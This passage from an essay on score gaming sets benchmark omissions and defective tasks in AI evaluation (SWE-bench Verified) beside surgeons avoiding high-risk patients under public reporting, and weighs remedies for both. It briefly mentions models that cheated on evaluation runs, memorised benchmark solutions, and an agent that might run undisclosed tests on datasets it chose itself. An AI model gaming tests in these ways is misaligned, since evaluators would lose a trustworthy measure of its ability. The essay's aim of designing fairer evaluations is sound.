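A rival that solved 73% of all 500 problems would be behind on the published figures but ahead if the missing problems counted as failures. The omission wouldn't change the ranking of two models ten points apart.

The strict calculation gives a lower limit, and the true effect is probably much smaller. A problem may not run on a company's computers because it needs internet access or an incompatible version of some software, which has little to do with how hard it is. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for such reasons and checked the effect using the benchmark's official leaderboard, where GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all the problems and would have scored 59.8% without those 16. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI may have left out different problems, but Epoch AI's check shows that omissions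 for technical reasons need not favour the developer.

### Removing defective tasks

Some hard problems should not count, because a model can answer them correctly and still fail. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in about 82 of them (59.4%).

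In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other defects.

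If nobody could solve the 82 defective problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems, all of them sound, would score 80% on the full benchmark and 95.7% with the defective ones removed. The higher figure would be the better measure of its ability. But a developer could get the same rise by dropping 82 sound problems that its model fails, so reviewers can't tell from the size of the rise whether a removal is legitimate. That depends on whether they can find a fault in the problem itself.

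The auditors checked only problems that o3 tended to fail. Such an audit finds defects that lower a model's score but misses many that raise it, such as tests that accept wrong solutions. Problems with those tests would mostly be among the other 362. If OpenAI had deleted the 82 problems, scores on the remaining problems might have been too high, and o3 might have gained more than models that fail different problems. A fairer repair would also check a random sample of the problems that models pass.

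OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores altogether rather than publish a higher score based on the repaired benchmark. One reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software. If 31 of the 400 solutions in the example were to defective problems, removing all 82 defective problems would give a score of 88.3% instead of 95.7%. Memorised answers to sound problems would still inflate the 88.3% score.

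OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, instead. Replacing a benchmark is also a choice of test, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that rankings of AI systems are fragile because they depend on which benchmarks people select. A developer might drop a benchmark because its models score badly on it, but OpenAI published examples of the defects and showed that models from Anthropic and Google could also recall solutions from the benchmark, so others can judge its reasons without having to trust its motives.

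## Designing scores that do not reward avoiding hard cases

A health department can't replace the patients who need surgery the way a developer can replace a defective benchmark, so it has to change how it counts those patients. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reviews nine ways to make doctors less afraid of treating the sickest patients. American states have tried several of these approaches.

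### Comparing actual deaths with expected deaths

A risk formula estimates each patient's chance of dying, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths. Suppose the formula is exactly right for the surgeon with 80 patients at a 1% risk and 20 at a 10% risk.

| | Operates on all 100 | Turns away 15 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on average | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Deaths the formula expects | 2.8 | 1.3 |
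| Unadjusted death rate | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least three deaths more than expected | 6% | 1% |
| Chance of at least twice the expected deaths | 6% | 14% |

Turning patients away nearly halves his unadjusted death rate. With perfect risk adjustment, however, his ratio of actual to expected deaths still averages 1, so refusing patients does not improve his adjusted score on average.

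Risk adjustment doesn't remove luck. A surgeon who fears a run of deaths that would bring in the state's reviewers is still safer refusing high-risk patients, because refusing lowers his chance of three excess deaths from 6% to 1%. If he fears a bad ratio of actual to expected deaths, refusing makes things worse over the year, because three deaths would be more than double the 1.3 expected. But surgeons decide about one patient at a time. If he has had one death against 1.3 expected, his ratio is 0.77. Another patient with a 10% risk will lower it to 0.71 if she lives and raise it to 1.43 if she dies, and he may think mostly about the possible increase.

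### How well the formulas predict for the sickest patients

Shahian and colleagues argue that current risk-adjustment formulas protect surgeons better than surgeons believe. Among 44,918 New York bypass patients in 1990–1992, 15.9% of the high-risk group died, compared with 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment, the two rates were almost the same, 2.94% and 3.02%. Englum and colleagues studied 494,955 bypass patients at 1,002 sites between 2008 and 2010. The fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had only 80% of the deaths expected under the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' formula. The result was similar when they simulated a "nightmare year" in which each hospital treated its riskiest patients from all three years. For angioplasty, Sherwood and colleagues found that the fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 91% of the expected deaths.

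These findings are reassuring about the averages, but they cover only patients who had the procedure. If surgeons had already turned away people who were sicker than their records suggested, the formula would look accurate for those who remained. The hospitals with the riskiest patients may also simply have been better. And in the New York data, only half the hospitals had a lower adjusted death rate with their high-risk patients included than without them. For the other half, leaving those patients out would not have made the rate worse and may have improved it, although none of the differences was statistically significant. (Shahian is an author of the Englum study and helped to build the society's formulas.)

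A formula can also overestimate every group's risk and still reward refusing high-risk patients. *The performance of EuroSCORE II in CABG patients in relation to sex* (Silverborn, Nielsen and Karlsson, 2023) compared actual deaths with those predicted by EuroSCORE II, a widely used European formula, for all 14,118 people in Sweden who had a first bypass operation without other heart surgery between 2012 and 2017. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.58 overall, 0.18 for low-risk patients, 0.57 for intermediate-risk patients and 0.78 for high-risk patients.

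The formula overestimated deaths among high-risk patients, but it overestimated them by a larger proportion among healthier patients, so surgeons can still improve their scores by avoiding hard cases. A surgeon with average results who refused all high-risk patients would lower his ratio of actual to predicted deaths from 0.58 to about 0.47. The paper gives two incompatible sets of sizes for the risk groups, and this estimate uses the set that agrees with its total number of deaths. Multiplying every prediction by 0.58 would correct the overall average but leave this incentive in place.

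The fit also varies from place to place. In a Polish registry, *Validation of EuroSCORE II in atrial fibrillation heart surgery patients* found a ratio of 1.03 overall and 0.96 for patients at very high risk. At a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found that 7.9% of patients died, while the formula had predicted 3.1%. We can't tell from those figures how much of the gap came from poor care and how much from using a formula built on other populations. Researchers can refit a formula to local data, as *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality (2026)* did with 45,016 Dutch operations. The refitted version also predicted deaths better in Sweden. According to CTSNet's summary of the study, the original tended to underestimate the risk of high-risk patients.

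### Recording patients as sicker than they are

Hospitals supply the data for the formula, so they can raise expected deaths by recording more illness. Suppose the surgeon operates on all 100 patients but records a lung disease for ten of the low-risk ones, which raises the formula's estimate of each one's risk of death from 1% to 4%. Expected deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.1, and his ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1 to 0.90.

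Something like this may have happened in New York. Green and Wintfeld found that the recorded share of bypass patients with kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%. Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed its definitions and that hospitals had under-recorded patients' illnesses in 1989. Both explanations could be partly right. Hannan and colleagues later found that some hospitals had exaggerated how ill their patients were and some had left out patients who died.

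The usual defence is an audit. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons checks 10% of its participants each year and finds that 96% to 97% of the data are accurate. That average is a poor guide to the accuracy of the few entries that matter most. In Massachusetts, a committee of experts reviews every angioplasty patient whom a hospital reports under "compassionate use", a category for people who are in a coma, on mechanical support for the heart or undergoing resuscitation. The committee confirmed only 91 of 128 such reports (71%) in 2009, and 78% in 2014.

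Massachusetts had added this category to its formula in late 2005, after the share of angioplasty patients who were in shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in two years of public reporting. Only 96 of 5,588 patients with shock or the most severe type of heart attack fell into the category, but 69.8% of those 96 died, compared with 4.5% of the others. By 2007 the share of patients in shock had risen to 1.7%. The timing suggests that better adjustment reassured doctors, though there was no comparison state.

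### Scoring everyone with the condition

A health department could score the results of everyone who has the condition, whether or not they had an operation. Let u(x) be the success rate of patients of type x whom the surgeon does not treat. In the notation used earlier for the acceptance rule, the score for the whole pool is

W = Σ p(x)[a(x)s(x) + (1 − a(x))u(x)]

and accepting slightly more patients of type x changes it by

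∂W/∂a(x) = p(x)[s(x) − u(x)]

Whatever the surgeon's own average is, accepting a patient now raises his score if she will do better with him than without him, which is what a good doctor would consider anyway. The table applies this scoring method to the four versions of the surgeon's choice, with 2.8 expected deaths among all 100 patients.

| What happens to the 15 patients | Ratio for patients he operates on | Ratio for all 100 |
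|---|---|---|
| He operates on them | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| They go without an operation they needed | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| They go without an operation that was more dangerous than their illness | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| A specialist operates on them | 1.0 | 0.73 |

This score exposes harmful refusals and gives credit for good ones, but it also counts people the surgeon never saw. Suppose ten more people in his district need the operation, and their own doctors never refer them. If each has a 25% risk of dying untreated and the formula predicts 10%, actual deaths rise to 5.3 and expected deaths to 3.8. His ratio becomes 1.39, although he has operated on everyone who was sent to him. Hospital networks and regions have more influence over referrals than one surgeon does, so it is fairer to apply the score to them.

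Shahian and colleagues consider the method feasible for heart attacks, where the diagnosis is clear and treatments are few. For many other conditions, nobody collects good clinical data on untreated patients, so the expected number of deaths would be a guess. The method has worked well in research, including the Medicare and English bowel-cancer studies described earlier, but its use for scoring doctors is still mostly a proposal. It also gives doctors a reason to keep hard cases out of the pool. British family doctors, for example, could improve their figures by not recording a diagnosis.

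### Leaving out or separating the sickest patients

New York tried a simpler remedy. In 2006 it stopped including angioplasty patients in its scores if they were in severe shock after a heart attack. In 2005, when they still counted, 83 such patients had angioplasty. The number averaged 139 a year over the next three years and was 236 in 2013.

Angioplasty for shock was becoming more common elsewhere too, so researchers compared New York with other states. McCabe and colleagues found that the share of New York's heart-attack patients in shock who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% in 2002–2005 to 39.7% in 2006–2012. After adjustment, the increase was 28%, compared with 9% in the comparison states. Bangalore and colleagues got a less favourable result. Healio (2016) reports that in their matched sample, New York's rate rose from 31.1% in 2002–2005 to 40.7% from 2008. But the odds of treatment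 rose by only 50% in New York, compared with 93% in Michigan, which had no public reporting and therefore no exclusion to introduce. McCabe's study used hospital records from whole states, while Bangalore's comparison with Michigan had only 2,126 matched patients. The exclusion probably explains some of New York's increase, but not all of it.

A score based only on treated patients can show a decline in quality even when the death rate among all patients falls. Among New York patients who had angioplasty for severe shock, the death rate rose from 33.7% to between 45% and 50%, presumably because doctors were taking on sicker people. Among all the state's heart-attack patients in shock, treated or not, the death rate in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, a larger fall than in the comparison states.

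A later exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010 New York stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Strom, McCabe and Waldo studied 26,379 heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (2017). Before the change, patients in New York were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than patients in other states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, and the shift from 21% to 18% could easily be chance. Deaths did not change relative to the other states either. The rule covered only some cardiac-arrest patients, so doctors may not have trusted it to protect their scores. They may also have had medical reasons for not performing angioplasty.

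Exclusions create a category that hospitals can misuse. In 2009 Massachusetts allowed hospitals to leave patients of "exceptional risk" out of their scores, and the state's experts confirmed only 7 of the 26 cases hospitals submitted (27%). Five years later the experts confirmed 18.2%. Exclusions also remove many of the deaths that distinguish good doctors from bad ones. In New York in 2011, the death rate for angioplasty patients without shock, unstable circulation or a very recent heart attack was 0.65%. At that rate, a doctor with 200 patients would expect 1.3 deaths, and about a quarter of average doctors would have none.

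Shahian and colleagues would therefore exclude only a tiny fraction of cases, possibly including emergency surgery for aggressive infections of the heart valves. *Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis* offers some support for excluding these operations, though its sample is too small to settle the matter. Of 70 patients who had surgery for such infections, 21 died, more than any of the three risk scores predicted.

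Massachusetts also publishes two angioplasty reports, one for patients with shock or the most severe heart attacks and one for the rest. In its 2014 report, 5.04% of the first group died, compared with 0.40% of the second. Accepting a patient in shock therefore can't worsen a doctor's figures for routine patients. But a doctor can still improve the figures in each report by refusing patients who are sicker than the formula suggests, and chance affects the results more because each group is smaller. Shahian and colleagues suggest publishing a combined report alongside the two.

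### Scoring hospitals instead of surgeons

Chance affects a hospital's death rate less than a single surgeon's because the hospital performs more operations. With the 100-patient surgeon's mix of cases, the standard deviation due to chance is 1.1 percentage points over 200 operations and 0.5 points over 1,000. A hospital can also give its hardest cases to its best surgeon without harming anyone's personal score.

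New York has partly adopted this approach. According to *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the state decided to leave emergency angioplasty out of individual doctors' results, starting with the 2018–2021 report, but keep it in hospitals' results. It acted after complaints that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and exaggerating illnesses, and planned to assess the effects over four years.

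Weak surgeons are hard to identify from a hospital's overall score, and hospitals can select patients too. After Massachusetts named programmes with high death rates, those programmes treated lower-risk patients. A larger number of cases is not always enough to make a score useful either. Cardiovascular Business reports that Sandhu and colleagues studied 67 New York hospitals and found public reporting of angioplasty results unhelpful for identifying high-quality care.

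Measuring more also reduces the effect of chance on a surgeon's score. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons combines deaths and complications from five common operations over three years. The score has a reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean that chance played no part in the differences between surgeons.

A state could also stop publishing a score that does little good. *Use of Report Cards and Outcome Measurements To Improve the Safety*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found 13 studies of surgical report cards from 2011 to 2023, none of them a randomised trial. The better-controlled studies tended to find no significant benefit, but they were too imprecise to rule one out.

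### Assigning cases at random

If a hospital assigned patients to surgeons by lottery and nobody could refuse, each surgeon would have the same mix of patients on average. The hospital could compare surgeons without adjusting for their patients' risk, so surgeons would gain nothing by recording extra illnesses. Some surgeons would still get harder patients by chance, especially surgeons with few cases.

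A lottery also stops the hospital from matching patients to surgeons by skill. In the earlier example of the strong and weak surgeons, that matching prevented about one death among 200 patients. A hospital could limit this loss by randomly assigning only some patients whose risk is low with either surgeon, but the score would then show little about how surgeons handle hard cases.

Britain's Work Programme assigned clients to firms at random, which made the firms' results more comparable. But the firms still neglected the clients who were hardest to place in jobs, because random assignment did not affect how much help each client got.

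### Paying more for hard cases

An extra fee for hard cases can offset the harm they do to a surgeon's reputation. The surgeon in the earlier example earned $1,000 per operation and $20,000 in new business per percentage point of survival, and came out $16,000 ahead by refusing all 20 high-risk patients. An extra $800 for each of those patients would cancel that gain, and any larger fee would make it more profitable to accept them all.

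This works only if the payment categories reflect what the surgeon knows. Suppose he can see that ten of the 20 patients face a 6% risk and the other ten face a 14% risk. Even with the extra payment, refusing the sicker ten gains him about $25,000 and costs him $18,000. He therefore treats the ten easier patients, collects the supplement for them, and turns the others away.

The Work Programme's results fit this calculation, since firms neglected the hardest clients within each payment group. The higher payments may still have had some effect, but no comparable programme ran without them to test this. Such payments give providers another reason to exaggerate how difficult their cases are.

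### Publishing coverage beside the score

The surgeon's report card could show that 98.5% of his patients survived and that he operated on 85 of the 100 people referred to him. A reader would then know to ask about the other 15. But his coverage would be 85% whether those refusals were harmful or justified.

Shahian and colleagues suggest that other doctors could review every patient who was referred and then rejected. This is still a proposal, but the study of 382 referrals at an English hospital shows that such patients can be traced. It would be harder to catch a surgeon who quietly asked cardiologists to stop sending him difficult cases, since those patients would never appear as referrals. (Heart surgery registries do check that hospitals submit all their operations. The society's database contained 98% of those billed to Medicare in 2012, but that figure leaves out people who had no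 operation.)

A stricter rule would count every refusal as a death. The surgeon's survival rate would then be 83.7%, and he would have a strong incentive to operate even on patients surgery would probably kill.

### Which remedies carry over to AI systems

Counting omissions as failures is much safer for a test of an AI model, because nobody is hurt when a model attempts a question it can't answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of a test's 400 easy questions right and 30% of its 100 hard ones. Its overall score is 78%. If the developer leaves out 80 of the hard questions, the score rises to 87%. If the evaluator then counts those 80 as wrong, the score falls to 73%.

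Cursor applied this rule to its programming model's invalid tool calls, and METR usually applies it to runs in which the model cheated. The rule is a mistake when the omission is justified, as when a model asks a useful clarifying question or honestly answers "I don't know". Defective questions need a separate solution. An evaluator could publish the list of questions and the permitted reasons for removing one before any model takes the test, then remove the same questions for every model.

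Fixing a test set in advance stops AI developers from raising a model's score by choosing easy cases, as whole-pool scoring does for surgeons, and it has fewer drawbacks. Every model can attempt every question, whereas a surgeon may be scored on patients whom other doctors never referred. Because the models face identical questions, they can be compared without a lottery to assign cases or a formula to adjust for risk. However, a fixed test can leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator can keep the questions secret or replace them, but outsiders then have to trust its choice of questions.

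Random assignment is more useful when the system would otherwise choose its own test. One proposal is for someone other than the research agent to draw four datasets at random from a list of 20. The chance that all four would be among the eight easiest is 1.4%, and an auditor could check the agent's logs for undisclosed runs on other datasets. The related method of context swapping, which moves learning systems between environments, worked in simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

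Reporting results by difficulty also works for AI systems. In the example above, the model scores about 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones whether or not the developer leaves out some of the hard ones, although the score on hard questions is less certain when only 20 remain. The evaluator has to define difficulty independently of the model being tested, for instance by how long the tasks take people. Otherwise, a developer could label a question as exceptionally hard because its own model fails it. In training, difficulty-aware sampling collects extra solutions to hard problems, which is similar to paying more for hard cases. Giving extra marks for hard questions in an evaluation, however, would make the ranking depend on whoever set the marks.

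The case for scoring hospitals instead of surgeons applies little to AI models. It depends on surgeons' fear for their reputations and on the small number of patients each one treats. A model has no career to protect, and an evaluator can run it on the same question hundreds of times, though repetition can't make up for having too few questions.

Whole-pool scoring is hardest for services already in use. A chatbot's operator can count the users who leave, but it usually can't tell whether they found a better answer elsewhere. It knows even less about people who never signed up because they had heard the service wouldn't work for them.
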